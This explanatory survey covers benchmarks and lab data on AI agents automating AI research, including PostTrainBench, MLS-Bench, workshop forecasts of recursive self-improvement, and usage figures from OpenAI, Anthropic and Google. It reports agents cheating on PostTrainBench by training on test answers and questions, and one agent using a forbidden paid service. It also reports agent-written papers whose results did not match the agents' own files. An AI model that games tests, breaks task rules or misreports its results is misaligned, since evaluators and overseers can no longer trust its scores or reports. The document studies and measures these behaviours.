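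The agent receives a base model, a target test, one H100 GPU, internet access and ten hours, but no starter code, training data or settings. It must hand in a trained model, which is then scored on the test. There are four base models, with 1.7 to 4 billion parameters, and seven tests in areas such as mathematics, coding, science and health advice, which makes 28 combinations. The agent may not train on the test data, tamper with the scoring code or substitute another model. A language model checks each run for cheating, and a flagged run gets the untrained model's score.

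To combine the seven tests, Rank and colleagues weight test i by

wᵢ = 1 / (score of the official model on test i − score of the base model on test i),

where the official model is the version that the developer post-trained itself. A point counts for more on tests where official post-training gained little. With these weights, the base models average 7.5 and the official versions 51.1. The best agent, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 in the company's own scaffold, averaged 23.2. On the average test it therefore closed (23.2 − 7.5) / (51.1 − 7.5), or about 36 percent, of the gap.

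That figure probably overstates what the models learned. Base models often fail because they answer in the wrong format, and a base model scores 18.1 without further training if its prompt includes a few worked examples. By the same formula, that closes 24 percent of the gap. Rank and colleagues expect agents to reach about 30 fairly easily by teaching format and instruction-following, and think the rest will take harder techniques, such as reinforcement learning. Nearly all the agents relied on supervised fine-tuning, the simplest method available.

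Agents did better on narrow targets. OpenAI's GPT-5.1 Codex Max trained Google's Gemma-3-4B to score 89 percent on a test of function calling, in which a model must write correct commands for other software. Google's own version scored 67 percent, but Google was building a general assistant, while the agent trained the model for only this test.

The same agent repeatedly trained on the answers to this test, which are available online in a dataset labelled "train". Flagged runs lose their score, so the 89 percent presumably comes from a run that wasn't flagged. Other agents also broke the rules. MiniMax M2.5 put all 448 questions from a science test into its training data ten times. In one run, GPT-5.1 Codex Max noted that it was not allowed to use OpenAI's paid service to generate training data, then did so about four and a half hours later, probably because the rule had dropped out of its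 working memory.

Claude Opus 4.6 had the most flags, 12 in 84 runs, and Rank and colleagues suggest that more capable agents find more ways to cheat. Their results are mixed on this point, because Gemini 3.1 Pro came second overall and had no flags. Either way, anyone who delegates this kind of work has to check how the agent got its score.

PostTrainBench's ten-hour limit also affects the agents' strategy. He et al. reproduced the setting and found that their agent's training set grew to 264,000 examples over the first four rounds, then shrank every round to 69,000. Smaller training runs left time for more attempts. When they replaced the time limit with a target score, the agent kept its training sets close to the maximum size. A PostTrainBench score therefore partly measures how an agent manages its time.

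Opus 4.6's score of 23.2 dates from March 2026, and both models and scaffolds have changed since. *TrainExplorer* (2026) uses the official protocol to compare newer general agents, including ones running on GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 4.8, with systems built specifically for post-training. *Training LLM Agents to Automate LLM Post-Training with RSI-Dojo* (2026) describes several of these systems. One, DataMaster, keeps a tree of alternative datasets and a shared memory of what worked. RSI-Dojo generates many post-training tasks so that a model can learn post-training directly and depend less on its scaffold. Outsiders can therefore use a public benchmark to train agents as well as to compare them.

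### MLS-Bench: inventing a method

An agent can do well on PostTrainBench using only known techniques. *MLS-Bench* (Lyu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tests whether agents can invent better methods that also work outside the setting where they were developed. The team comes from ten universities, including UC Berkeley, Princeton and Tsinghua. Two Princeton AI centres supported the work, and one of its leaders has grants from the US National Science Foundation.

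MLS-Bench has 140 tasks in 12 areas of machine learning. In each task, the agent may change only one component, such as the optimizer, the algorithm that adjusts a model's parameters. The learning-rate schedule counts as part of an optimizer, so an agent could try the late drop from the earlier example. But it could not gain an advantage by training for longer or, in tasks that involve the model's design, by making the model much bigger. Each task includes code for at least three strong human methods, and the agent's method has to work in at least three settings, such as different datasets or model sizes.

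On each measure, the worst of the human methods scores 0 and the best scores 50. Let u be the agent's lead over the worst method divided by the best method's lead over it. For measures with no upper limit, the scoring rule simplifies to

score = 100 × (3ᵘ − 1) / (3ᵘ + 1).

An agent that matches the best human method has u = 1 and scores 50. An agent with twice that method's lead has u = 2 and scores 80. The task score is the geometric mean over the settings, which penalises uneven results. A method that scores 80, 80 and 5 in three settings gets about 32 overall, though its ordinary average is 55.

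| | First attempt | After up to three tests |
|---|---|---|
| Best human methods | n/a | 42.6 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 28.1 | 36.0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 26.5 | 34.9 |
| GPT-5.4 | 19.5 | 27.8 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 18.1 | 26.3 |
| Qwen 3.6 Plus | 16.5 | 23.2 |

The human figure is below 50 because different methods often win in different settings. Lyu and colleagues conclude that current agents are far from reliably surpassing human methods. That is true on average, but agents matched or beat the human methods in two areas that matter a great deal to a frontier lab. In optimization and theory, Opus 4.6 scored 50.1 against 41.3 for the human methods, and in language models, Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 43.8 against 43.7. The models date from May 2026 or earlier, and each agent had at most 20 actions and three tests per task, far fewer than a lab could allow.

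More attempts helped on easier tasks, but the gains soon levelled off. In some experiments, extra searching improved the scores the agent could see but worsened the hidden scores. Human experts who read the submissions found that agents mostly recombined parts of the methods in front of them and presented the result as new.

Another experiment resembles the approach that Karpathy expects frontier labs to take, in which agents try ideas on small models first. For five pretraining tasks, Lyu and colleagues replaced two of the three full-size tests with a computing budget that agents could use to test models of various sizes before submitting a method. Most agents did worse than with three full-size tests, and only GPT-5.4 improved. Claude Opus 4.6 used a lot of compute and still did worse. Choosing which small experiments to run seems to be a separate skill, and these agents were poor at it.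 However, the experiment covered only five tasks, and the largest model had only 345 million parameters.

### Four other benchmarks

Other public benchmarks test different parts of the work.

| Benchmark | Task | How answers are scored | Published by |
|---|---|---|---|
| MLE-bench | Compete in 75 past Kaggle competitions | Each competition's measure, against the human leaderboard | OpenAI |
| CORE-Bench | Reproduce the results of published studies from their code and data | A program checks the reproduced results | Princeton University |
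| MLR-Bench | Carry out research on 201 topics from conference workshops | Language models grade each stage and the finished paper | National University of Singapore |
| AIRS-Bench | Work on 20 machine-learning problems in seven categories | Comparison with the best published result | Meta, with university researchers |

Two of the four benchmarks come from frontier labs, so the labs supply some of the public tests as well as the models. MLE-bench is one of the best known. *Can LLMs Do Rocket Science?* (2026) reports that MLE-bench tasks would take a person anywhere from under two hours to more than ten. Rank and colleagues cite work from 2025 in which an agent with an advanced scaffold reached medal level in up to 47 percent of the benchmark's 75 competitions. GPT-5.6 Sol's 77.3 percent in Du and colleagues' test is more recent, but it covers only 22 Kaggle competitions and isn't directly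 comparable.

Lyu and colleagues compared their benchmark, MLS-Bench, with 19 others. They judged that only three of the 19, including MLR-Bench, fully require a new method, and that none fully tests whether a method works in several settings. They chose the criteria with MLS-Bench in mind, so it predictably does well, but the comparison still shows how much of public testing is about using existing methods.

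MLR-Bench covers more open questions, but relies on language models to grade the answers. Zhang, Wang and colleagues at Cornell University show why this is risky. They had three agents write 117 computer science papers and scored them with an automated reviewer given only the manuscript. On a separate set of 200 human-written conference papers, human reviewers scored accepted papers 1.52 points higher than rejected ones on a ten-point scale, while the automated reviewer scored them only 0.25 points higher.

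When AI reviewers could also see the code and logs, the average scores of all three agents' papers fell. The reported results did not match the agent's own files in 77 percent of Kimi Code's papers and 5 percent of those by OpenAI's Codex. A grader that reads only the paper would miss most of these mismatches. MLR-Bench also grades individual stages, which may help, but its graders could make similar mistakes.

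### The Georgetown workshop

Benchmarks measure what an agent can do on a set task, but not whether that ability speeds up research as a whole. People from frontier AI companies, government, universities and civil society discussed this question at a closed workshop in July 2025, which lasted a day and a half and led to the report by Toner and colleagues. Toner's co-authors include a former office director at DARPA, the US defence research agency, and researchers at Microsoft and Redwood Research, a nonprofit that works on AI safety.

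Participants agreed that frontier companies already use their best models to build better ones, and most expected this to increase. They also broadly agreed that an intelligence explosion, in which AI improves itself at an accelerating rate, is possible and warrants preparation now, but they differed widely on how likely it is. Most of those with strong views expected either rapid progress to very advanced systems or slower progress that levels off well short of them.

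Evidence did little to settle the dispute, because each camp could explain results that seemed to favour the other. For example, models at the time struggled to operate a mouse and keyboard. This suggested limited general intelligence to people who expected slow progress, but people who expected fast progress could blame poor software tools and predict that better tools would fix the problem.

People disagree about what rapid progress would show. If agents take over a growing share of research tasks, some will see the start of a feedback loop. Others reply that these are the easy tasks, the ones people can describe and check, so rapid progress on them only means reaching the next bottleneck sooner. Nobody can tell in advance whether a bottleneck is absent or just hasn't appeared yet.

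Toner and colleagues suggest tracking agents' progress through four levels of work: engineering, running experiments, coming up with ideas, and setting strategy. The time between the lower levels might help predict when agents will reach the top one. But data on the upper levels may only arrive shortly before full automation, too late to be of much use as a warning.

### Lists of research tasks

Measuring how much AI research has been taken over by agents requires a list of the tasks involved. Owen's interview study, published by the nonprofit research group Epoch AI in 2024, divided the work into six categories: creating hypotheses, designing experiments, running them, analysing results, communicating, and studying other people's work. Toner and colleagues roughly match these to the two main research jobs at a frontier company. Research scientists mostly create hypotheses and design experiments,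 research engineers mostly run the experiments and analyse the results, and both communicate and study other people's work.

Epoch AI's longer list of more than sixty tasks, described earlier, is more detailed. This is useful because a job can change a lot while its title stays the same. If agents take over running experiments, an engineer may spend the freed time designing them. The number of engineers would then stay the same, but a record of tasks would show the change.

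Still, a task list doesn't show how much of a researcher's time each task takes. Suppose agents do 50 of 60 tasks and people do the other ten. If those ten take up most of a researcher's week, the agents have saved little time. If they take an hour, research could speed up a great deal, until something else, such as computing power, limits it. Rank and colleagues note that in interview studies, including Owen's, AI researchers disagree substantially about how soon automation will come and name computing power as a main constraint.

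### Would faster research feed on itself?

Economic models estimate how automating AI research would affect the pace of progress. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) points out that forecasts of explosive progress often assume AI systems will soon do AI research themselves, and cites a 2026 paper by Cunningham and colleagues as one example. But even full automation would not guarantee acceleration, because each discovery may be harder to make than the last.

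A simplified model shows what the argument turns on. Suppose each improvement in AI makes research m times as fast, while the next improvement takes d times as much work. If the latest improvement took Tₙ months, the next one takes

Tₙ₊₁ = Tₙ × d / m.

If m is larger than d, progress accelerates. If d is larger, progress slows even though AI is doing more and more of the research. Toner and colleagues call these outcomes "explosion" and "fizzle", and refer readers to an analysis by Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson of the research group Forethought.

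The workshop also discussed Amdahl's law, a rule from computing about partial speed-ups. If a share p of the work becomes s times as fast and the rest stays the same, then

overall speed-up = 1 / ((1 − p) + p / s).

If agents do 80 percent of the work ten times as fast, research as a whole becomes about 3.6 times as fast. Even infinitely fast agents could not make it more than five times as fast, because the remaining 20 percent would still take as long as before.

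The table combines the two rules. The first improvement takes 12 months, and each one doubles the speed of research unless the limit of five prevents it. The numbers are illustrative.

| Improvement | Each needs 1.5 times as much work | The same, but a fifth of the work stays at human speed | Each needs 3 times as much work |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 12 months | 12 months | 12 months |
| Second | 9 | 9 | 18 |
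| Third | 6.8 | 6.8 | 27 |
| Fourth | 5.1 | 8.1 | 40.5 |
| Fifth | 3.8 | 12.2 | 60.8 |

In the first case, the waits shrink so fast that an endless series of improvements would fit into 48 months. No real process could do that, so some other limit would have to apply. The second case is identical for the first three improvements, and then the waits start to lengthen. Someone watching only those first three could not tell the two cases apart, which is the problem the workshop ran into.

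Participants also described an "expanding pie" scenario, in which people keep finding new kinds of work that AI cannot yet do. In it, human researchers would remain central, though progress could still be very fast.

The equations are public, but outsiders have little evidence for choosing values of m and d, because the best data would come from inside the labs. Toner and colleagues recommend tracking, among other indicators, how much computing power a company needs to train a model to a fixed level of error. If that amount falls faster as agents do more of the research, automation is probably speeding up progress. Some companies have begun to measure this, but they may regard the figures as commercially sensitive.

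### Small models and released agents

Most published tests use small models because large ones cost too much. The largest models in PostTrainBench have 4 billion parameters, and testing one agent on all 28 combinations costs up to about $840 in rented GPU time, plus the charge for the agent's own model. Running all of MLS-Bench takes about 705 hours on an H100, or roughly $2,000 at the rental prices Rank and colleagues give. A university can afford this, but researchers can learn little from work at this scale about a training run with thousands of GPUs, where hardware routinely fails and a mistake can waste weeks.

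Lyu and colleagues partly address this by requiring a scaled-down experiment to rank known methods in the same order as the original study. Meeting this requirement is good evidence that the small version compares those methods fairly, but a new method could still do well at small scale and fail at a larger one.

Public tests also mostly cover models that anyone can buy access to. According to Toner and colleagues, companies often use new models in their own research before release, and nobody outside knows how large the gap is between internal and released models. Government institutes could test unreleased models if companies gave them early access. So far, they have contributed to the public literature partly by working with universities on released models. Six researchers at the UK AI Security Institute co-wrote the study by Kirgis and colleagues, which used shadow evaluations. In these,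 researchers grade an agent's attempt at a question from their own unpublished paper.

A realistic test of work inside a lab would need the lab's code, data and records of past experiments. Toner and colleagues note that such materials are either proprietary, so only the company can run the test, or public, so the models may already have been trained on them.

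## The view that the work that matters is inside frontier labs

Public tests cannot reproduce the conditions inside a frontier lab, where researchers now hand work to agents every day, with huge numbers of GPUs and sometimes unreleased models. On this view, anyone who wants to know how AI is changing AI research should look at that work, most of which outsiders cannot see.

On this view, if AI begins to improve the models that do AI research, it will probably do so at a frontier lab first. When an agent at a lab finds a better way to train, the lab can use it in the next frontier model, which may then do more of the research. An improvement that an outside group finds usually ends up in a scaffold or a small model, because outsiders cannot retrain Claude or GPT. The argument doesn't require the labs to have a secret method, and their agents may run in much the same kind of loop as The AI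 Scientist or autoresearch.

Nearly all the evidence comes from the companies, in figures that they chose to release. OpenAI has given the most detail.

### More agent hours than human hours

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) describes how the company's research staff use coding agents. It measures this use mainly in agent-workdays, each of which is eight hours of running time. By mid-August, the research organisation was using 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday. Until June, the agents had run for fewer hours than the people worked.

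An agent's running time is an unreliable measure of how much it produces. An agent that watches a training run overnight may log a full workday while doing very little, and monitoring was one of the uses that grew notably between January and August. But an agent can sometimes write in an hour what would take a person a day. The human side of the ratio is also imprecise, because OpenAI counts everyone in its research organisation as a researcher, including people who build infrastructure or manage projects.

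OpenAI also sorted the text its agents produced by Epoch AI's six stages of research. In January most of it was research and infrastructure code. By August the agents were producing more text at every stage, but high-level planning was still a tiny fraction of the total. Fewer people now come to the office hours that several teams set up for colleagues whose experiments had broken, and one team has stopped holding them. The number of experiments per active experimenter reached a record in August, though OpenAI notes that its computing power had also grown a lot.

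The company concluded that it had reached its goal of an automated "research intern", a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. It aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028. The current system still needs a good deal of direction. Over the previous six months, people stepped in at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours.

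OpenAI published a second report in November, also titled *Research acceleration* (2026). According to the Russian technology site iXBT's *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), agent time had risen from 0.5 to 5.7 agent-workdays per researcher per day. By mid-October, more than two thirds of researchers ran at least four agents at once, and over a tenth ran at least 16. Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la* (2026) dates the 0.5 figure to May, so agent time grew elevenfold in about five months. The 5.7 figure is per calendar day, while September's 3.1 was per workday of human labour, so the two don't form a trend.

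### What the agents finish without help

The November report also estimates how often agents complete a research task on their own. For tasks that would take a person two to four hours, the rate rose from 23 percent in March to 46 percent in October. For tasks of four to eight hours, it rose from 13 to 35 percent.

For the September report, OpenAI had an AI classifier read the records of agents' sessions, estimate how long each task would take a person, and judge whether the agent had succeeded. It left out sessions whose outcome was uncertain. That probably removed some open-ended work, because success on open-ended tasks is hard to judge.

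The rates differ greatly between kinds of work, which the averages don't show. OpenAI's summary gives the rates for monitoring, launching runs and inference code. The iXBT article adds rates for technical questions and training environments, and TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* covers the three broader categories.

| Kind of work | Tasks completed without help |
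|---|---|
| Monitoring training runs | 79% |
| Answering technical questions | 72% |
| Communication (broad category) | 69% |
| Analysis (broad category) | 58% |
| Building research infrastructure (broad category) | 43% |
| Launching training runs | 35% |
| Building environments to train and test models | 29% |
| Code for inference, the systems that run finished models | 25% |

Public benchmarks suggested that agents are best at writing and tuning code, but inside OpenAI, some of this work is among the tasks they do worst. Inference code, for example, has to fit a large, fast-changing system that serves many users, whereas a benchmark task usually comes in a tidy folder with a program that scores the answer.

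A success rate below half can still save time. Suppose a task takes a researcher T hours, an agent succeeds with probability p, and briefing the agent and checking its work takes c hours. If a failed attempt is worthless and the researcher has to start again, the expected time with the agent is

c + (1 − p) × T,

which is less than T whenever c is less than p × T. For a three-hour task at March's rate of 23 percent, delegation pays only if briefing and checking take under 41 minutes. At October's 46 percent, the researcher can spend up to 83 minutes. The value of the agents therefore depends heavily on how quickly someone can spot a bad result, and TechRadar notes that work that looks finished can contain mistakes that take a lot of correcting.

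OpenAI warns that the rise from March to October may partly reflect a change in which tasks researchers delegate. With the success rates in the table, agents would average 38.5 percent if a quarter of all tasks were monitoring and the rest were inference code, and 52 percent if half were monitoring. Researchers may instead have delegated harder tasks as the agents improved, in which case the published figures understate the progress.

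### Where the ideas came from

OpenAI asked its researchers where the main ideas behind two recent models came from. For GPT-6 Astra, released in September, the pretraining researchers credited people with every central idea they named and said models had helped implement those ideas. For GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November, some described working out ideas in conversation with Codex, the company's coding agent. Infobae reports that one researcher credited Codex with key insights. Another said the main idea was their own but worked well only after Codex suggested a change. Researchers in post-training and safety monitoring credited people with all the ideas they named for both models.

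These answers rely on memory, and people may remember their own contributions better than a tool's. It is also hard to assign credit for an idea that emerged from a long exchange. Still, the answers are consistent with the tiny share of agent output that goes into planning, and with researchers' complaints that agents lack "research taste" and produce "AI slop" that needs close review. One researcher thought people were still better at judging which ideas deserve attention but had no confidence that this would last.

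The evidence on where ideas come from weakens at least the stronger versions of the view that the important work is internal. OpenAI's researchers still supply nearly all the main ideas, as people do for most public research agents. The lab also has a quick way to test those ideas on commercially important models.

### Anthropic's code and its automation index

As of May 2026, Claude wrote more than 80 percent of the code merged into Anthropic's codebase. Before the company released its coding agent, Claude Code, in February 2025, the share was in the low single digits. In the second quarter of 2026, the typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day as in 2024. Anthropic says this figure almost certainly overstates the productivity gain, because lines of code measure quantity, not quality.

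The codebase also covers much more than AI research. In April, for example, Claude shipped over 800 fixes that cut one class of errors in the company's paid service by a factor of a thousand. The engineer in charge estimated that a person would have needed four years, but the fixes did not improve the next model. In an example closer to research, an upgrade started to crash tens of thousands of training jobs. An engineer gave Claude access to the cluster and a little text about the problem, and within about two hours Claude had traced the crashes to one obscure debugging setting.

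In a March survey, 130 research staff at Anthropic gave a median estimate that they produced about four times as much with Mythos Preview, then the company's newest model, as they would with no AI. Anthropic thinks the true figure was somewhat lower.

Anthropic also tested Claude's judgement on 129 moments in real research sessions when a researcher had taken a wrong turn. Different models saw the record up to that point and suggested a next step. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the session had ended, then compared each suggestion with what the researcher had done. The company's best model in November 2025 won 51 percent of these comparisons, and the best in April 2026 won 64 percent. Because Anthropic chose moments when the researcher had gone wrong, the test doesn't show that Claude has better judgement than its researchers. It is more useful for comparing models with each other.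 No outside group could run the test, because it requires records of how frontier researchers work.

Anthropic's index of research automation is meant to measure the whole process. It put the share of the company's AI R&D that Claude "leads" at 26 percent in August 2026, up from under 1 percent in February. According to Infobae, "leads" means almost the same as level 4 on Epoch AI's scale, where Claude can do most of a task under supervision. None of the tasks Anthropic measured reached level 5, which would mean running entirely without people.

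The index is a better guide to delegation than the code share because it covers research tasks and rates who is in charge of them. However, Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings. If Claude tends to overrate its part in a project, for instance by giving too little weight to a researcher's short remark that changed the project's direction, the index will overstate delegation. An outsider would need the company's work records to check this.

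### Google's figures

In April 2026 Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, said that AI generated 75 percent of the company's new code, up from 50 percent the previous autumn. EconoTimes' *Google Says AI Generated 75% of Its New Code* (2026) notes that engineers still had to approve it. By October Pichai was calling that percentage "meaningless" because AI now influences every piece of code the company touches. He instead cited a one-third drop in the number of changes engineers had to undo, according to Hindustan Times' *Sundar Pichai says AI now influences almost all code at Google*.

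Another iXBT article, *Google заявляет о самоулучшающемся ИИ. Собственный отчёт компании не видит ускорения* (2026), gives more useful figures from Google DeepMind's safety report on its model Gemini 4 Argon. The share of pull requests, or proposed changes to shared code, that staff delegated entirely to an agent rose from 7.5 percent in April to 11.9 percent in September. People still had to edit the other 88 percent, even though AI wrote more than three quarters of DeepMind's production code. Similarly, Anthropic's figures show that Claude wrote over 80 percent of the code but led 26 percent of the research. The share of code that AI writes is therefore a very poor guide to how much work a company has delegated.

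The DeepMind report found no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI research. It drew on a survey of 12 senior managers and specialists, who said people were still essential for choosing directions, designing experiments and working out why training had gone wrong. Argon solved only about half the tasks in an internal test.

Google co-founder Sergey Brin said the company was "starting to get onto that RSI treadmill", where RSI stands for recursive self-improvement. Later that month, Pichai said Google was "pretty far from the end state". Both could be right, since Brin was talking about the start of the process and Pichai about its end. Vihan Jain, who leads DeepMind's work on self-improvement, made a more telling remark. He suggested that things change when a post-training team starts asking for a quota of Argon use instead of chips. Such a team must think that more agent time will help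 it more than extra experiments.

### Models and data that outsiders lack

Labs use new models in their own research before anyone else can. Anthropic's charts have separate entries for Mythos Preview when only staff had access and for the same model after release. OpenAI recently published a measure of its pretraining progress that includes a model it has not released. The measure is log-perplexity, the average of

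−ln(probability the model gave to the token that actually came next)

over a text that the model has not seen. A lower number means better predictions. The newsletter writer Zvi, in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, points to a large improvement from GPT-5.2 to GPT-6.2 and a further one from GPT-6.2 to the next internal model. This is direct evidence that OpenAI has something better than what it sells, though the measure leaves out post-training, which accounts for much of the recent progress. OpenAI also admits that the test text was short.

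Private data may give the labs a second advantage. HeadTopics' *Google、自社LLMでAIコード作成比率75%超えの開発効率革命*, a news repost and so a weak source, describes a model that Google trained on a trillion tokens of its own development history, including code reviews, the steps engineers took to fix failed builds, and logs from running systems. In a blind test on 29,000 of Google's developers, the model needed 23 percent fewer exchanges per task than the general-purpose Gemini 2.5 Pro, and developers left 17 percent more of its code unchanged after two weeks. The gains are useful but not enormous, and Gemini 2.5 Pro was already an old model by then. Google's engineers are due to present the method at a software engineering conference. The training data will presumably stay private, so outsiders could copy the method but not the model.

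Finally, the labs can quickly move large amounts of computing power between frontier models. In August, OpenAI tightened security around GPT-6 Astra after early evidence that the model might have critical hacking abilities. Within a week, the computing power used for reinforcement learning on Astra-class models had fallen by 59 percent. Work on other models rose by 17 percent, offsetting about 85 percent of the loss, and researchers told OpenAI they had found other uses for the spare capacity. For comparison, an agent in PostTrainBench gets one GPU for ten hours.

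### Five times the budget, or 46 times

Spending on agents also shows the difference in scale. OpenAI's two reports price each researcher's agent use at the rates outside customers pay, and TechRadar gives the figures for September.

| Agent use per researcher per day | Mid-August | September | October |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median researcher | over $600 | $1,500 | $2,400 |
| 90th percentile | over $7,000 | $11,000 | $23,000 |

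In public research, Kirgis and colleagues, who tested agents on questions from unpublished papers, gave an agent $3,000 of model use for a six-day project, or $500 a day. In October, the median OpenAI researcher used $2,400 a day, 4.8 times the agent's budget, and a researcher at the 90th percentile used 46 times that budget. The agent's budget was generous by academic standards, since a paper from The AI Scientist costs roughly $15.

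The comparison is rough, partly because it compares spending on one project with spending by one person. A researcher who splits $2,400 a day evenly between four projects spends $600 on each, hardly more than the public study did. A researcher at the 90th percentile with four projects would still spend 11 or 12 times as much on each as the study did. Some of the money also goes to tasks outside any project, such as technical questions.

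Using list prices is another problem. OpenAI presumably pays less than its customers do to run its own models, so the $2,400 figure measures use rather than OpenAI's costs. The same sum can also represent very different amounts of work. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* lists prices for GPT-6.2 Astra of $40 per million tokens written and 40 cents per million tokens of cached input, which is text the system has already processed and can reuse. At those prices, $2,400 buys 60 million tokens of new text or six billion tokens of cached input. Agents reread their own records at every step, so cached input may account for most of a large bill. The rise since August may also partly reflect a move to more expensive models.

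The OpenAI figures cover only the agents' own model use, not the experiments they launch. A lab's advantage may well be largest in computing power for experiments.

The agents in the public study left more than half of their budget unspent, so they used less than $250 a day, about a tenth of what the median OpenAI researcher used. But because they had money left over, lack of money didn't limit them, and a budget of $2,400 a day might have changed nothing. At OpenAI, people start the agents, often many at a time, redirect those that go wrong and think of new work for them. If the labs do have an advantage in know-how, it may lie in finding productive uses for so much agent time, though nobody outside the labs can tell how much of that time is productive.

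### Whether heavy use speeds up research

OpenAI warned in September that overall progress would probably not keep up with its usage figures, because of bottlenecks such as computing power and the tasks that are hardest to automate.

Measures of model capability show a much smaller change than the usage figures. OpenAI uses its own version of Epoch AI's capabilities index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. On that version, OpenAI's models have gained 16.4 points a year since August 2025, while Epoch AI measured a gain of 14 points a year for the world's best models since late 2024. OpenAI's figure is 17 percent higher, but the two versions use different benchmarks, and OpenAI's models score higher on OpenAI's version. Google's internal index, based on 92 tests, rose by 0.091 points a month before April 2026 and 0.118 points a month after, but the difference was not statistically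 significant. Argon scored above the trend, which Google attributed to more investment and computing power.

These results don't rule out an acceleration. Most of the growth in agent use at OpenAI happened after May 2026, and a model released in the autumn reflects many decisions made before May, so any effect on the models would show up later.

OpenAI also asked 101 research staff what they would give up to keep the best coding agents for three months. The median answer was 40 percent of their team or, in a separate question, 30 percent of its computing power. If six people with agents are worth as much as ten without, each person with agents does the work of about 1.7 people. That assumes output grows in proportion to the number of staff. If the last few people on a team add less than the first few, as is likely, the gain is smaller. The result is well below the fourfold gain that Anthropic's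 staff reported seven months earlier, when models were weaker. OpenAI's question was hypothetical, but a gain below 1.7 is easier to reconcile with the slow-moving indexes than a gain of four.

The writer Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, uses the labs' own data to argue that agents are much less capable than people think. He calculates that agents succeed 80 percent of the time on real internal tasks about nine minutes long at Google and 16 minutes long at OpenAI. The OpenAI figure already allows for vague or impossible requests and faulty tools. Estimates extrapolated from public benchmarks are roughly six hours for Google and nine for OpenAI, or 41 and 33 times as long. He also finds that the OpenAI figure grew much more slowly from June to October than forecasts based on such benchmarks implied.

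An 80 percent success rate is a strict standard, and agents can be useful well below it, as the three-hour example shows. But if Naam is right, internal agents are less impressive than a reader of public benchmarks would guess. That would count against the assumption that the labs are hiding something far more advanced. The calculation also supports the view that the most important evidence is internal, because nobody could have made it from public tests.

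METR estimated that progress at Anthropic had become nearly twice as fast and gave AI most of the credit, but the role of spending is disputed. Naam cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who attribute much of the speed-up to faster growth in inputs such as spending, without settling how much AI contributed. When a lab buys more chips and uses more agents in the same year, readers cannot tell from its published totals how much of the speed-up came from each.

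### How far behind outsiders are

Outsiders can now buy a model that OpenAI considers a serious research tool. GPT-6.2 Astra went on sale on the day of the November report. Zvi notes in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* that it is the first model OpenAI has released that meets the "High" threshold for AI self-improvement in the company's safety framework. OpenAI's staff had already been using it, but paying customers probably got access at most months later.

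Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, are months rather than years behind the best closed models. In the Kaggle test by Du and colleagues, Kimi-K3 and GLM-5.3 came within about one competition of GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI has since released GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, so GPT-5.6 Sol is no longer the best closed model. Kaggle competitions are also narrow tests, and the lag may be longer in work that calls for judgement. Open models are even further behind the models that labs use internally.

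OpenAI's success rates give an idea of how much such a lag matters. In October, a group seven months behind would have had agents like those OpenAI used in March, which completed 23 percent of two-to-four-hour tasks on their own, compared with 46 percent for OpenAI's October agents. That is a serious handicap, but the weaker agents are still useful, and the group could expect to match OpenAI's October agents by the following May.

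A fixed lag in time produces a larger capability gap when the leaders move faster. At OpenAI's pace of 16.4 index points a year, a group six months behind trails by about eight points. If agents doubled that pace, the same lag would mean a gap of about 16 points, and the group would have much weaker tools than the labs. Open models could therefore fall further behind in capability while staying the same number of months behind, but only if the labs' agents speed up research.

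## The view that labs publish selectively

Frontier labs have published detailed papers on automated AI research, some with code, but they mostly release totals about the agents that help build their own models. They may decide how much to publish by subject, giving full details of work on safety, benchmarks and bounded problems with a clear score, but only summaries of how agents help build their main models. This is an inference from what the labs have released, not a particular author's position.

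If this view is right, the labs' safety papers should contain enough method, data or code for outsiders to repeat the work. Published work on making models more capable should be rare, or confined to toy problems. When an agent works on a model that a lab sells, outsiders should learn little more than that the work took place.

### Training a strong model on a weak model's labels

Anthropic has published the most on the safety side. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* (April 2026), Wen, Qiu and colleagues gave a team of agents a research problem about supervision. People usually train a model by showing it correct answers. If models become more knowledgeable than their supervisors, some of those answers will be wrong and nobody will be able to tell which. To study this in advance, researchers use a small model in place of the human supervisor and a larger one in place of the more knowledgeable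 system.

The small model, the teacher, had half a billion parameters, and the larger one, the student, had four billion. In the main task, each example was a question with two candidate answers, and the model had to pick the one people preferred. The teacher labelled the training examples, getting some wrong, and the student trained on those labels. A student might learn to copy its teacher's mistakes, but a good method could bring out what it learned in earlier training, so that it answers correctly where the teacher was wrong.

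The score is the share of the performance gap that the student recovers:

gap recovered = (student − teacher) / (ceiling − teacher).

Here "student" and "teacher" mean the two models' accuracies on test questions, and "ceiling" means the student's accuracy after training on correct labels. If the teacher gets 60 percent right and the ceiling is 80 percent, a student at 64.6 percent scores 0.23 and a student at 79.4 percent scores 0.97.

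The study's main result is that AI agents scored higher than its researchers. Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four methods from earlier papers, and their best score was 0.23. Nine agents running on Claude Opus 4.6 then worked for five days, or 800 hours in total, and reached 0.97. The computing and model use cost about $18,000.

### How the nine agents worked

Each agent had its own sandbox, a sealed-off workspace with tools for training models and code for the methods the researchers had tuned, but without the correct labels. An agent could propose an idea, test it using little compute, train a student and send the student's answers to a remote server, which returned the score. The agents posted their findings to a shared forum and could download each other's code.

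Wen and colleagues compared two ways of starting the team. In one, every agent chose its own direction. In the other, each received a different, deliberately vague direction, and this team improved faster and finished higher. To see why, they sorted the agents' ideas into eleven families and measured diversity at each moment as

H = −Σ pₖ log₂ pₖ,

where pₖ is the share of agents working in family k. If all nine agents pursue the same kind of idea, H is 0, and if each pursues a different kind, it is about 3.2. Without assigned directions, the agents soon crowded into a few families, such as having the student train on its own predictions.

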